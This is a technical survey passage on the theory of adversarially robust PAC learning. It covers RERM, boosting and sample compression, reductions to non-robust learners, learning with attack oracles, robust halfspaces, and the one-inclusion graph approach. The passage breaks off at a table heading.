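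c/T ≥ 0.648 − 6.2·ln(M)/T.

After 70·ln M rounds, the right-hand side is above 5/9. At every altered point of every training example, at least 5/9 of the chosen candidates are then right, so their majority vote has no robust errors on the sample. Montasser and colleagues use a standard version of this procedure, called α-Boost, which differs only in its constants.

The number of voters still grows with log m. The last step reduces it to a number N of order d\* by drawing N of the T candidates at random. Here the candidates act as the data, and the points of the input space act as the functions to be estimated. These functions have VC dimension d\*, so uniform convergence does hold for them. With positive probability, the fraction of correct votes in the small group differs from the fraction in the large group by less than 1/18 at every point at once. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, more than half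 of the small group is then right at every altered point. The learner can search for a group with this property, so the final result does not depend on a random draw.

### Why a vote rebuilt from few examples generalizes

Each of the N voters is the output of RERM on n training examples. Anyone who knows H, U and the RERM procedure can therefore rebuild the whole vote from s = n·N examples, a number of order d·d\*. Montasser and colleagues show that the classical theorem on sample compression still applies to the robust loss. If a classifier rebuilt from s of the m training examples makes no robust errors on the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

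robust risk ≤ (s·ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − s).

To prove this, suppose first that the positions of the s examples in the sample are fixed in advance, say as the first s. The classifier depends only on those examples, so the other m − s are fresh test data. If its robust risk is above ε, the chance that it makes no robust error on the test data is less than (1 − ε)^(m−s), which is at most exp(−ε(m − s)). The learner actually picks the positions after seeing the data, but there are only mˢ ways to choose them in order. The chance that any of these choices produces a classifier with robust risk above ε and no robust training errors is therefore at most mˢ·exp(−ε(m − s)), and setting this equal to δ gives the bound.

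The proof sums over selections of training examples, so the bound doesn't depend on how many patterns of robust loss the class can produce. It holds even when the robust loss class has infinite VC dimension. For example, a classifier rebuilt from 100 of 10,000 training examples has a robust risk of at most 9.4% with probability 99%. With 100,000 training examples, the bound falls to 1.2%.

To bring the bound down to ε, the sample must satisfy m ≥ (s/ε)·ln m, roughly. With s of order d·d\*, Montasser and colleagues obtain a sample size of order

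(d·d\*/ε)·log(d·d\*/ε) + (1/ε)·log(1/δ).

The learner's plan comes from ordinary classification. Freund and Schapire had used boosting to compress a sample of m points to about d·log m of them, which still grows with m. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015), by Moran and Yehudayoff, removed the dependence on m by using the dual class to reduce the number of predictors in the vote. Montasser and colleagues add the collection of altered points and replace ERM with RERM. Boosting works on altered points, which the learner never observed as data, but RERM on the original training examples classifies all their alterations correctly, so the learner can store those examples instead.

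### How large the dual dimension can be

The bound d\* ≤ 2^(d+1) − 1 follows by contradiction. If d\* were at least 2^(d+1), some 2^(d+1) classifiers in H would produce every pattern of answers across different points. We could label each of these classifiers with a different string of d + 1 bits. For each position in the string, there would be a point at which every classifier's answer matches its bit in that position. The classifiers would produce every labeling of these d + 1 points, so H would shatter them, which contradicts the definition of d.

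A class that reaches the bound is just as easy to build. It has 2^(d+1) − 1 classifiers and one input for each possible pattern of their answers. This gives d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1, but the class has too few classifiers to shatter d + 1 points. Halfspaces are at the other extreme, with d\* = d. The table shows the product d·d\*, which determines the sample size up to constants and logarithms.

| d | Largest possible d\* | d·d\* in the worst case | d·d\* for halfspaces |
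|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 4 |
| 5 | 63 | 315 | 25 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 100 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 41,943,020 | 400 |

With d = 10, ε = 0.05 and all constants set to 1, the first term of the sample size is about 5.3 million in the worst case and about 15,000 for halfspaces. Ordinary learning needs a sample of order d/ε, which is 200 with the same settings.

A class with a large d\* can still be easy to learn robustly. The class just described has only 2,047 classifiers when d = 10, so its robust loss class has a VC dimension of at most 10, and RERM learns it from a small sample under any attack. The factor d\* comes from the proof, where it is the number of voters that the compression argument has to store. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues asked whether the dependence on d could be linear, and Montasser confirmed in August 2026 that it can.

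They also suggested that better compression schemes for ordinary learning might help. Researchers have conjectured for three decades that every class has a scheme of size proportional to d. The general bound remained exponential in d until Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) constructed schemes of size of order d²·log²d in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*. Their theorem concerns ordinary classification, whereas a robust learner would need a scheme whose rebuilt classifier is also right on every alteration of the examples the scheme didn't store.

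If each input has at most k alterations, the learner's sample size need not depend on the dual dimension. The m training examples then have at most km altered points, so boosting needs only about log(km) rounds, and the unthinned vote can be rebuilt from about d·log(km) examples. The sample size is of order d·log(k)/ε up to logarithmic factors. In 2019 this was a large improvement on the bound known for RERM. Montasser and colleagues didn't know whether the improvement required an improper learner, and the later d·log k bound for RERM shows that it doesn't.

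The method also works for more than two labels. The same bounds hold with d replaced by the graph dimension, the largest number of labeled examples on which the classifiers in H can be right and wrong in every combination.

### From the realizable to the agnostic setting

So far we have assumed that some classifier in H is robustly correct on the whole sample. Montasser and colleagues remove this assumption by adapting an argument that David, Moran and Yehudayoff used for ordinary learning in 2016.

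The learner first calls RERM on all m examples and discards those on which the returned classifier makes a robust error. Because RERM makes as few robust errors as possible, the remaining examples form a largest subsample on which some classifier in H makes none. If the best classifier in H makes robust errors on 80 of 1,000 training examples, for instance, 920 remain.

The learner then boosts on this subsample, with two changes. The weights belong to whole examples, and a classifier counts as right on an example only if it is right on all of U(x). Each round also replaces RERM with the realizable learner described above, run with ε = δ = 1/3, for which it needs m₀ examples. For any weights on the remaining examples, the realizable learner must produce a classifier with weighted robust error at most 1/3 from some m₀ of them. Otherwise, it could not succeed with probability 2/3 on samples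 drawn according to those weights.

After 1 + 48·ln(920) rounds, or about 329, more than half of the classifiers are robustly right on each of the 920 examples. More than half then give the correct label for any alteration of such an example, so their majority vote is robustly right on all 920 examples. The vote can make robust errors only on the 80 discarded examples, so its robust training error is at most 8%. This is no worse than that of the best classifier in H, even though the vote need not belong to H.

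It remains to show that the training error is close to the true robust risk. The learner can rebuild the vote from m₀·T examples, where T is the number of rounds, so compression works here too. The training error is no longer zero, however, and an error rate estimated from m examples typically deviates by about 1/√m. The excess over the best robust risk in H is therefore of order

√( (m₀·T·ln m + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

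Since T is of order log m, the agnostic learner needs a sample of order (m₀/ε²)·log²(m₀/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε². Comparing the learner with the best classifier in H doesn't require uniform convergence either, because it needs a reliable estimate of only that one classifier's robust risk.

The reduction works with any realizable learner, and a smaller m₀ directly improves the agnostic result. Montasser reused it this way in 2026. But it always adds some logarithmic factors and, as Hanneke and Shaeiri point out, it can't give the best possible agnostic rate.

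### The cost of running it

Montasser and colleagues estimate that the realizable learner needs on the order of m^d RERM calls, plus order m^(d·d\*) time and memory for the weights in boosting. For intervals on a line, where d = d\* = 2, a sample of 1,000 requires a million RERM calls and a trillion weights. With the same sample size, a class with d = 2 and the largest possible d\* of 7 would need 10⁴² weights. These figures are too low, because they treat n as equal to d, whereas n is a multiple of d and appears in the exponent.

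For a neural network, each RERM call means a complete run of adversarial training. The calls can all run in parallel because the subsamples are known in advance, but the boosting rounds must run in sequence because each round's weights depend on the candidates chosen earlier. Karbasi and Larsen proved in 2024 that this is a general limitation of boosting. An algorithm that can only call its weak learner as a black box may need exponentially more calls to save a substantial number of rounds.

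Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their learner might not be practical. They present it as a reason to try improper methods such as bagging. They also ask whether the same result can be achieved with only polynomially many calls to RERM, or even ERM, in terms of m, d and d\*.

### Predicting numbers instead of labels

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (Attias and Hanneke, 2024) extends the method to regression, where the correct answers and the predictions are numbers between 0 and 1. The robust loss of a function h on an example (x, y) is the largest value of |h(z) − y| over all z in U(x), or a fixed power of it. The learner must achieve an average robust loss within ε of the best in H.

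For real-valued functions, the fat-shattering dimension plays the role of the VC dimension. A class shatters a set of points at scale γ if each point can be given a reference level such that, for every way of labelling the points "high" or "low", some function in the class is at least γ above the level at each high point and at least γ below it at each low point. The dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For the class of all functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] whose slope stays between −1 and 1, shattered points must be at least 2γ apart, so the dimension is 6 at γ = 0.1 and 51 at γ = 0.01. It is finite at every scale but grows without limit as γ shrinks.

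Attias and Hanneke prove that a class is robustly learnable under any attack if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. Their learner also runs RERM on small subsamples, reduces the altered points to a finite set and boosts, but two of these steps need changes. Real-valued predictions rarely agree exactly at two points, so each point in the finite set represents altered points at which all candidates have nearly the same loss.

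The other difficulty is that boosting relies on mistakes being concentrated on particular examples. A real-valued function can have a moderate error everywhere, in which case changing the weights has no effect. Counting a prediction as wrong only when it misses by more than a fixed cutoff doesn't suit a target function that is accurate on some examples and far off on others. Attias and Hanneke show that a fixed cutoff gives an error of √OPT + ε, where OPT is the lowest robust loss in the class. If OPT is 0.04, the error is 0.2 + ε.

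They therefore give each example its own cutoff. The learner first runs RERM on the whole sample and records the robust loss of the resulting function on each example. A candidate then counts as correct at an altered point if its loss there exceeds the value recorded for that example by at most a small amount. This handles the agnostic setting without first discarding any examples.

One of the two algorithms returns the average of the chosen candidates. It trains each candidate on a larger subsample, so that at every altered point all but about an ε fraction of the candidates are close to the cutoff. No loss exceeds 1, so the others add at most about ε to the average loss. Because the loss is convex, the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the losses.

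This learner is proper if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The functions of limited slope are an example, since averaging two of them can't exceed the slope limit. This doesn't contradict the 2019 impossibility theorem, which is about classes of two-valued functions. Such a class is never convex if it has more than one member, because the average of two different classifiers takes a value between the two allowed values at some point.

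Guaranteeing a proper predictor takes more data. Write F for the fat-shattering dimension at a scale proportional to ε, and F\* for its dual. The averaging algorithm needs a sample of order F³·F\*/ε⁵, up to logarithmic factors. The second algorithm returns the median of the candidates and needs only F·F\*/ε². The median is accurate if more than half of the candidates are, so weaker candidates and smaller subsamples are enough. However, the median of functions in a convex class need not belong to the class. F\* can be exponential in the fat-shattering dimension, as d\* can be in d. Attias and Hanneke leave open whether these sample sizes can be improved and how to compute such predictors efficiently.

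## 2020–2021: Robust learning from an ordinary learner or from an attacker

The 2019 learner needs a procedure that solves RERM and a full description of the attack, and in practice either may be missing. In 2020 and 2021, Montasser and several co-authors worked out what one can still prove in these cases. An ordinary learner can replace RERM, and the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of k, the number of alterations per input. A learner that doesn't know U can learn from an attacker instead, but the resources it needs then depend on the Littlestone dimension, which is never smaller than d and can be infinite when d is 1. For linear classifiers, RERM itself is tractable under most of the attacks people study.

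### From an ordinary learner to a robust one

An ordinary learner takes no account of attacks. Given enough examples that some classifier in H labels perfectly, it returns a classifier with low ordinary error. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) uses such a learner as a black box. The reduction may choose the data for each call and inspect the result, but it can't change how the learner works. The learner may be improper, as long as the classifiers it can return form a class of finite VC dimension. In the bounds below, d and d\* are the dimensions of that class.

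In the realizable setting, one could try adding every altered point to the training set and running the ordinary learner on the result. If the learner is exact ERM, this works, because a classifier that is right on every altered point is a solution to RERM. But an ordinary learner generally promises only a low error, and even a few wrong altered points can mean a robust error on every example. The reduction removes these last errors by boosting, the reweighting procedure that the 2019 learner also uses:

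1. List the altered points of all m training examples, at most mk in total, and give them equal weights.
2. Draw m₀ points from the list according to their weights, and replace each with the training example it came from.
3. Build a classifier with no robust errors on these examples. To do this, list their altered points and boost on this smaller list, with the ordinary learner supplying one classifier per round. Then thin the resulting majority vote to about d\* members.
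4. On the main list, lower the weight of every point that this vote gets right, and go back to step 2.
5. After enough rounds, thin the collection of votes to about d\*·log d\* and return their majority vote.

Step 3 serves the same purpose as RERM. Because k is finite, the list of altered points is available from the start, so the reduction calls the ordinary learner only as often as boosting requires. The 2019 learner had to train on every small subsample in advance.

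Each of the two nested loops takes a number of rounds proportional to log(mk), so the number of calls is of order (log m + log k)² + log(1/δ). The paper's version of boosting takes 112·ln(n) rounds on a list of n points. With a thousand examples and a thousand alterations of each, that is about 1,550 rounds per loop and at most 2.4 million calls, not counting repeats when the ordinary learner fails. With a million alterations of each, the number of calls grows by a factor of 2.25.

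The required sample size doesn't depend on k, by the same compression argument as in 2019. But step 3 returns votes, which form a richer class than the predictors they combine, with a VC dimension of order d·d\*·log d\*. The subsamples must therefore be larger, and the total sample size is of order d·d\*²/ε up to logarithmic factors. So replacing RERM with an ordinary learner multiplies the known bound on the sample size by about d\*.

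Memory is a bigger obstacle, because the list has up to mk entries, far too many to store for attacks on images like those in CIFAR-10. Montasser and colleagues note that the list is unnecessary if one can sample from U(x) according to the boosting weights and compute the sum of those weights. The weights depend only on how many earlier classifiers were right at a point, but sampling according to them may still be difficult.

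### Why the number of calls has to grow with k

Montasser and colleagues also prove that no reduction can avoid the logarithm. For every large k, they construct an attack that can alter each input in k ways. Under this attack, for any reduction there is a class and an ordinary learner with error ε that the reduction must call at least log(k)/log(2/ε) times. The bound holds for samples of up to k⁹/8 examples, which is more than 10²⁶ for k = 1,000, so more data hardly helps.

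In the proof, the ordinary learner has a queue of classifiers that ends with the target, the one with zero robust risk. All of them classify the unaltered inputs correctly. The first is wrong on a fraction ε/2 of the altered points in each group of k, and each later one corrects all but a fraction ε/2 of its predecessor's errors, chosen at random. An ordinary learner only has to return a classifier with error at most ε on the submitted data, so when called, this one returns the first in its queue that does.

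The reduction isn't given the class, so it can't locate the remaining errors and concentrate its data on them. For some outcome of the random choices, each call then reveals at most one more classifier from the queue. With k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, the first four classifiers leave about 50,000, 2,500, 125 and 6 errors per group, so four calls are not enough. As long as every group contains an error, the reduction has to guess some labels near every unseen example, and its expected robust risk is at least 1/4.

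A gap remains between this bound and the upper bound, which contains the square of the logarithm. The lower bound also relies on the assumption that the reduction is not given H, and someone who trains a known architecture has more information than this assumption allows.

### Ordinary learners in the agnostic setting

The reduction above assumes that some classifier in H has zero robust risk. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. It is motivated by patch attacks, in which an attacker covers part of an image with a printed patch. There are exponentially many possible patches, but an earlier defence by Xiang and co-authors reduced the problem to classifying images correctly under a polynomial number of masks. That defence trains by ERM on masked copies of the images.

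Ahmadi and colleagues use thresholds on a line to show how badly this can fail when no classifier is perfect. Suppose there are 200 training examples with 100 alterations each. One threshold gets a single alteration wrong for each of 99 examples, and another gets all 100 alterations of one example wrong. ERM selects the first because it makes 99 errors instead of 100, but the first has a robust error of 49.5%, compared with 0.5% for the second.

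The remedy is an algorithm that Feige, Mansour and Schapire proposed in 2015 for finite classes. It uses the same kind of game between ERM and an attacker that Attias and colleagues used in 2018. Each example has a fixed total weight, which the algorithm redistributes only among that example's alterations. After 32·ln(k)/ε² rounds, the majority vote has a robust risk of at most 2·OPT + ε, where OPT is the lowest robust risk in H. With k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm makes about 22,000 ERM calls, regardless of the size of the training set.

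The factor 2 arises because the learner returns a majority vote instead of a randomly chosen voter. If at most a fraction q of the voters err on average over the examples, even at each example's worst alteration, then at least half of them can err together on at most a fraction 2q of the examples. When the best classifier in H has a robust risk of 30%, the guarantee is a robust risk of at most about 60%, which is of little use. The proof also relies on uniform convergence of the robust loss, which holds here because k is finite.

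Errors can be concentrated in a few places even when the average robust error is low. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a robust error of only 1%, where the errors all fall on adjacent video frames. To control the error in each of g groups of inputs, they add an outer loop of 9·ln(g)/ε² rounds that raises the relative weight of the groups with the highest robust error. With ten groups and the settings above, this brings the total to about 52 million ERM calls. They present the method as a proof of concept and don't recommend boosting for neural networks, which may have too much capacity to benefit from it.

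### When only an attacker knows the perturbation set

Nobody can write down the set of all images that look the same to a person, but programs can search for them. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) therefore studies what a learner can do when it has no description of U and can only query an attacker. A perfect attack oracle takes a classifier f and an example (x, y), and either confirms that f is correct on all of U(x) or returns a point in U(x) that f misclassifies. The inner search of adversarial training is an imperfect version of this oracle.

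When U is unknown, an ordinary learner is no longer enough. The 2020 paper describes a case with two training examples and 2k other points. A random half of these points are alterations of the first example, and the rest are alterations of the second. Each attack reveals the correct label of only one point, and an unhelpful ERM procedure reveals almost nothing more, so the reduction needs at least k attack calls. With U known, the number of learner calls grew only with log k.

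A mistake-driven learner does better. It receives one input at a time, predicts the label, learns the correct one, and changes its classifier only after a mistake. Suppose each input has p features, each present or absent, and the label is +1 if any feature from an unknown relevant set is present. The learner starts by treating all p features as relevant. Whenever it wrongly predicts +1, it removes every feature present in that input from its list of relevant features. Each mistake removes at least one feature, so the learner makes at most p mistakes, regardless of how long the sequence is or who chooses the inputs.

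The best possible mistake bound for a class H is its Littlestone dimension, written ℓ here. It is defined using complete binary trees with an input at each branching point, where one branch stands for the label +1 and the other for −1. ℓ is the greatest depth of such a tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some classifier in H. An adversary can force ℓ mistakes by walking down this tree and always declaring the learner's prediction wrong. Littlestone showed in 1987 that a learner can always make at most ℓ mistakes. The learner keeps all classifiers that fit the labels so far and predicts the label that would leave a set with the larger Littlestone dimension, so each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

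For 1,024 thresholds on a line, ℓ is 10, because the adversary can halve the number of remaining thresholds each time by asking about the middle point. For the class of all thresholds on the real line, ℓ is infinite, although d is 1 in both cases.

### Training on witnesses

Montasser and colleagues combine the attack oracle with a mistake-driven learner in a procedure called CycleRobust. It goes through the training examples in order and uses the oracle to attack the current classifier at each one. If the oracle returns a witness, the learner updates on the witness and its correct label. The procedure stops after a full pass without a successful attack. The learner makes at most ℓ updates, so the number of attack calls is about mℓ.

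CycleRobust closely resembles adversarial training, but uses a mistake-driven learner in place of gradient descent. It always ends with zero robust errors on the sample, and it needs a sample of order (ℓ + log(1/δ))/ε. According to the 2021 paper, no comparable guarantee was known for adversarial training.

The proof again uses compression, in a sharper form. The final classifier depends only on the s ≤ ℓ examples that led to updates, and removing any others from the sample leaves it unchanged. Divide the sample into 2s equal blocks. The s important examples lie in at most s of them, so training on those blocks alone would give the same classifier, and the other half of the sample serves as test data. There are fewer than 4ˢ ways to choose s blocks out of 2s, compared with the mˢ choices of examples in the 2019 argument. This gives

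robust risk ≤ 2·(s·ln 4 + ln(1/δ))/(m − 2s)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For s = 100 and m = 10,000, the bound is 2.9% with probability 99%, while the 2019 bound was 9.4%.

CycleRobust's sample size depends on ℓ, but a second learner from the same paper needs only about d·d\*²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. It follows the 2019 plan, with CycleRobust in place of RERM. To find a finite set of representative altered points without knowing U, it submits an artificial classifier to the oracle. This classifier is right at a point only if the pattern of the candidates' answers there is already on the learner's list, so every witness adds a new pattern. A gradient-based attack would be useless here because the classifier has no slope to follow.

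The number of attack calls for this second learner is ℓ times a factor exponential in d²·d\*², again up to logarithms. Ignoring logarithms and constants, this factor is about 65,000 for d = d\* = 2 and 2⁶²⁵ for d = d\* = 5. Montasser and colleagues asked in 2021 whether a factor polynomial in d and d\*, or even in d alone, would be enough. Montasser answered the first question in August 2026 using his result on bagging. Bagging needs few RERM calls, and CycleRobust can carry out each of them.

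The agnostic setting requires more calls. A weighted vote of mistake-driven learners reaches a robust risk of 2·OPT + ε with about m² attack calls. The version that reaches OPT + ε with a sample size independent of ℓ tries every subsample to find the largest one on which some classifier in H is robustly correct, and this step alone takes 2ᵐ·ℓ calls.

### How many attacks must succeed

The Littlestone dimension also limits how many attacks can succeed against a system already in use. Suppose the attacker sees the current classifier and each new example, and submits an altered version of the example. The learner then finds out the correct label and can update. If some classifier in H has zero robust risk, every successful attack is an ordinary mistake of the learner, so Montasser and colleagues conclude that at most ℓ attacks ever succeed. This holds for any U, even if the attacker changes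 tactics.

For thresholds, no learner can do much better. Suppose an unknown threshold divides a row of points, with a positive example at one end and a negative one at the other. The attacker can replace either example with any point on the same side of the threshold. To be robust, the learner must find the threshold, but each successful attack leaves, on average, at least a quarter of the remaining possibilities. With 1,025 possible thresholds, every learner suffers at least 5 successful attacks in the worst case, and the best learner suffers at most 10. The same argument gives a lower bound on calls to a perfect attack oracle. This bound holds even if the learner knows the distribution of clean examples exactly, so unlimited clean data would not help.

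For a general class, the lower bound is only of order log log ℓ, which is about 4 even for ℓ = 1,000,000. The bound still grows without limit as ℓ grows, so a class is learnable with a bounded number of perfect attack calls only if ℓ is finite. This excludes thresholds on the real line, whose ℓ is infinite, even though they are easy to learn robustly when U is known and consists of intervals of fixed radius. With 32-bit numbers, however, there are only about 2³² distinct thresholds, so ℓ is about 32.

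Real attack programs such as PGD sometimes miss witnesses. A learner can still train against such a program. It keeps each classifier until an attack succeeds, and stops once about log(ℓ/δ)/ε attacks in a row have failed against the same classifier. With ℓ = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 140 attacks. If some classifier in H withstands the program completely, then with high probability the program will succeed against the learned classifier on at most 5% of future examples. The guarantee covers only the program used in training, so a stronger one may succeed far more often.

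### Linear classifiers, where RERM is tractable

All these results give the number of calls, not how long each one takes. In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) study the computing time of RERM for halfspaces. In the realizable setting, RERM has to find weights w with y(w·z) > 0 for every training example (x, y) and every z in U(x). There may be infinitely many conditions, but each is linear in w, so the solutions form a convex set.

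The ellipsoid method can find a point in such a set. It maintains an ellipsoid that contains the solutions and tests its centre w. If w makes a robust error, there is a witness z with y(w·z) ≤ 0, while every solution v has y(v·z) > 0. The witness defines a plane with all solutions on one side, and the method continues with a smaller ellipsoid that contains the part of the current one on that side. The number of tests is of order p²b, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the solutions and the data.

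The remaining step is to find witnesses efficiently. If the attacker can change each coordinate by at most r, the worst alteration of x is x − y·r·sign(w), which takes a single calculation to find. In general, Montasser and colleagues require a separation procedure for U. Given x and z, it must either confirm that z is in U(x) or return a plane with z on one side and U(x) on the other. U(x) need not be convex. A halfspace that classifies every point in a set correctly also classifies every weighted average of those points correctly, so the set of these averages can replace U(x). The condition is close to necessary, since even computing the robust loss of a given halfspace efficiently requires an approximate version of such a procedure.

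For norm balls, where uniform convergence holds, this makes the whole learning problem tractable, and with a proper learner.

Wrong labels break the method, because the set of solutions may then be empty. Montasser and colleagues handle random label noise, in which each label is flipped independently with probability η < 1/2. Even the correct halfspace then has a robust risk of η, so the target becomes η + ε. Their algorithm reaches this target efficiently for perturbation balls in any of the usual norms. According to Montasser's thesis, its running time is polynomial in p, 1/ε, the inverse of the attack radius and 1/(1 − 2η), among other quantities. The 1/(1 − 2η) factor is 5 at a noise rate of 40% and 50 at 49%. When the noise follows no such pattern, as in the agnostic setting, learning halfspaces is intractable under standard assumptions, even without an attacker.

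### Where robust learning is computationally hard

An efficient ordinary learner doesn't always imply an efficient robust one. Bubeck and co-authors showed in 2019 that, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, there is a learning problem that has a fast algorithm when there is no attacker but no fast robust algorithm. Awasthi and co-authors found a more natural example in the same year. They replaced the weighted sum in a halfspace with a polynomial of degree 2 and let the attacker change each coordinate by up to a fixed amount. Ordinary learning of these classifiers is tractable in the realizable setting, but robust learning is not, even with a weak accuracy requirement, unless NP = RP, which is widely believed to be false.

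Finding a witness is harder for polynomials of degree 2 than for halfspaces. A halfspace uses a weighted sum, so the attacker can choose the best shift of each coordinate separately. In a polynomial of degree 2, the effect of shifting one coordinate depends on the shifts of the others, and finding the best combination is NP-hard in general. This hardness does not contradict the reduction to ordinary learning, which makes few calls to the ordinary learner but has to search through all the alterations between calls.

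The strength of the attack can also determine whether a class is tractable. Gourdeau and co-authors studied rules that require several features to be present at once. Montasser and colleagues report that these rules are robustly learnable when the attacker can change on the order of log p features, but not when the attacker can change more than that, even if every combination of features is equally likely.

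## 2022: The best learner for a given class and a given attack

The sample sizes so far depend mostly on d and d\*, which describe the class H but not the attack. For some attacks, these sample sizes are far too high. In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) construct a learner for every pair of a class H and a perturbation map U, with a sample size within a constant factor of the best possible. They also define a dimension of the pair (H, U) that is finite exactly when robust learning is possible. The learner is not practical to run, because it has to consider every dataset that could occur.

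### An easy problem with infinite VC dimension

Linear classifiers on inputs with infinitely many features, with boundaries that pass through the origin, have infinite VC dimension, so without an attacker no finite sample size is enough for every distribution. If an attacker can replace all features except the first 10 with any numbers, a classifier that puts weight on a feature the attacker controls is always robustly wrong. That leaves the classifiers that use only the first 10 features, which have VC dimension 10. The learner can therefore delete the other features and fit an ordinary linear classifier, with a sample size proportional to this dimension.

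So finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. The 2019 guarantee gives no useful bound in this example, since its sample size grows with d. RERM still works, because the robust loss class has VC dimension 10. In other cases RERM fails, and so does every similar method.

### Learners that know the attack only near the training data

Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it has access to H and the perturbation sets of its training examples, but not those of other inputs. RERM, adversarial training and the 2019 learner are all local.

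To show what local learners miss, they use infinitely many triples of points Aᵢ, Bᵢ and zᵢ. Every classifier in H labels every Aᵢ +1 and every Bᵢ −1, while the labels of the zᵢ occur in all combinations, so d is infinite. The attacker can turn exactly one of Aᵢ and Bᵢ into zᵢ, and a coin toss for each triple decides which. (The point zᵢ never occurs as a clean input. The attacker could turn it into both Aᵢ and Bᵢ, so no classifier in H would be robustly right on it.)

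Let the data be uniform over the 6m inputs Aᵢ and Bᵢ of the first 3m triples. A local learner with m examples has seen nothing of at least 2m triples. For each of these it has to label zᵢ without knowing the coin toss, so it is wrong with probability 1/2, and a wrong label means a robust error on one of the 6m inputs. Hence

expected robust risk ≥ 2m · (1/2) · 1/(6m) = 1/6.

A learner with full knowledge of U needs no examples. When it receives zᵢ, it looks up whether the point came from Aᵢ or Bᵢ and answers accordingly.

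This gap can be infinite only when d is infinite, because the 2019 learner is local and succeeds whenever d is finite. The gap can still be large when d is finite. For example, with 3,000 triples, d is 3,000, and a local learner with 1,000 examples has an expected robust risk of at least 1/6 under some attack. Montasser and colleagues point out that randomized smoothing is non-local in this sense, because it uses the perturbations of the new input when it predicts.

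### The one-inclusion graph for ordinary learning

The best robust learner generalizes a rule for ordinary learning that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1988. In that rule, the learner knows the labels of all but one of m inputs. The rule uses a graph with a node for each labeling of the m inputs that H can produce, and an edge between any two labelings that differ at exactly one input. If the known labels leave both answers possible for the remaining input, an edge joins the two completed labelings. Choosing a direction for every edge (an orientation of the graph) therefore settles every prediction in advance, because the learner picks the labeling that the edge points to and predicts the label it gives the remaining input.

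For thresholds and three inputs in order, the nodes +++, −++, −−+ and −−− form a chain with three edges. Suppose all edges point towards +++. If the true labeling is −−+ and the middle label is missing, the learner wrongly predicts +1. If either of the other two labels is missing instead, it predicts that label correctly. In general, the number of edges leaving a node is the number of mistakes the learner makes when each label of that labeling is hidden in turn.

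Haussler and co-authors proved that some orientation has at most d edges leaving any node. The reason is that the graph never has more than d edges per node. *Polynomial-in-r bounds for forbidden traces of uniform hypergraphs* (2026) includes a proof by induction on the number of inputs. Remove one input, and let N be the number of different labelings that remain. Of these, N₂ come from two nodes each, one with +1 at the removed input and one with −1, so the graph has N + N₂ nodes. Its edges are of three kinds:

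- N₂ edges change the label of the removed input.
- The other edges, if we count any that coincide after the removal only once, are edges between the N remaining labelings. By induction, there are at most d·N.
- An edge can coincide with another only if both of its ends are among the N₂ labelings. Those have VC dimension at most d − 1, because H shatters any set that they shatter together with the removed input. This adds at most (d − 1)·N₂.

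The total is d·(N + N₂), as claimed. The same bound holds for every part of the graph, because removing labelings can't increase the VC dimension. Alon and Tarsi showed in 1992 that the densest part of a graph determines how small the number of outgoing edges per node can be made. *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) uses their result for the same purpose.

So at most d of the m held-out predictions are wrong, which means the leave-one-out error is at most d/m. If all m examples come independently from the same distribution, the test example is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected error after m − 1 training examples is also at most d/m. For thresholds and 99 training examples, the bound is 1%. This argument doesn't use uniform convergence, since it doesn't involve comparing training error with true error.

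This bound holds only on average over samples. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the rule would also have the best possible error with high probability. According to *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses* (Gao and Qian, 2026), Aden-Ali and co-authors refuted this with orientations that are optimal on average but have a much heavier tail of bad samples.

### A graph of whole datasets

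This argument fails when an attacker can alter the test input. The learner receives an altered input z in place of the clean input x, and z doesn't come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it can't be swapped with them. The graph also depends on the test input, so two alterations of the same x can lead to different graphs and different predictions, at least one of which is wrong.

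Montasser and colleagues avoid both problems by using the global one-inclusion graph, a single graph that doesn't depend on the sample. Its nodes are all labeled datasets of size m on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors. If two datasets share m − 1 examples and their remaining examples are (x, y) and (x′, −y), an edge joins them for each alteration z in both U(x) and U(x′). Each edge represents a situation in which the learner has the m − 1 shared examples, receives z, and can't tell whether it came from the clean input x or x′, which have opposite labels.

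An orientation again yields a learner. Given m − 1 training examples and an input z, the learner lists every clean example (x, y) that the attacker could have turned into z and that forms a node when added to the training examples. Each listed example gives a dataset with label y. If all of a dataset's edges for z to datasets with the opposite label point toward it, the learner predicts its label. This can't hold for two datasets with opposite labels, since the edge between them points only one way. If it holds for no dataset, the learner predicts +1.

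If none of the edges for the true example (x, y) point away from the true dataset, the prediction is right for every z in U(x). The number of robust leave-one-out errors is therefore at most the number of examples in the dataset with at least one outgoing edge, which Montasser and colleagues call the adversarial out-degree. It counts examples rather than edges because each example causes at most one robust error, however many perturbations fool the learner. If the adversarial out-degree is at most c for every dataset, the expected robust risk after training on m − 1 examples is at most c/m.

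A small instance has just two of the triples, and the attacker can reach zᵢ from both Aᵢ and Bᵢ. No classifier is robustly correct on both Aᵢ and Bᵢ, so no dataset contains both. For m = 2, the datasets with one example from each triple are {A₁, A₂}, {B₁, A₂}, {B₁, B₂} and {A₁, B₂}. They form a ring in this order, with each dataset a neighbour of the next. Directing the edges around the ring in the same order gives a rule that labels z₂ the same as the known example from triple 1, and z₁ the opposite of the known example from triple 2.

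| True dataset | Prediction for z₁ | Prediction for z₂ | Robust error on |
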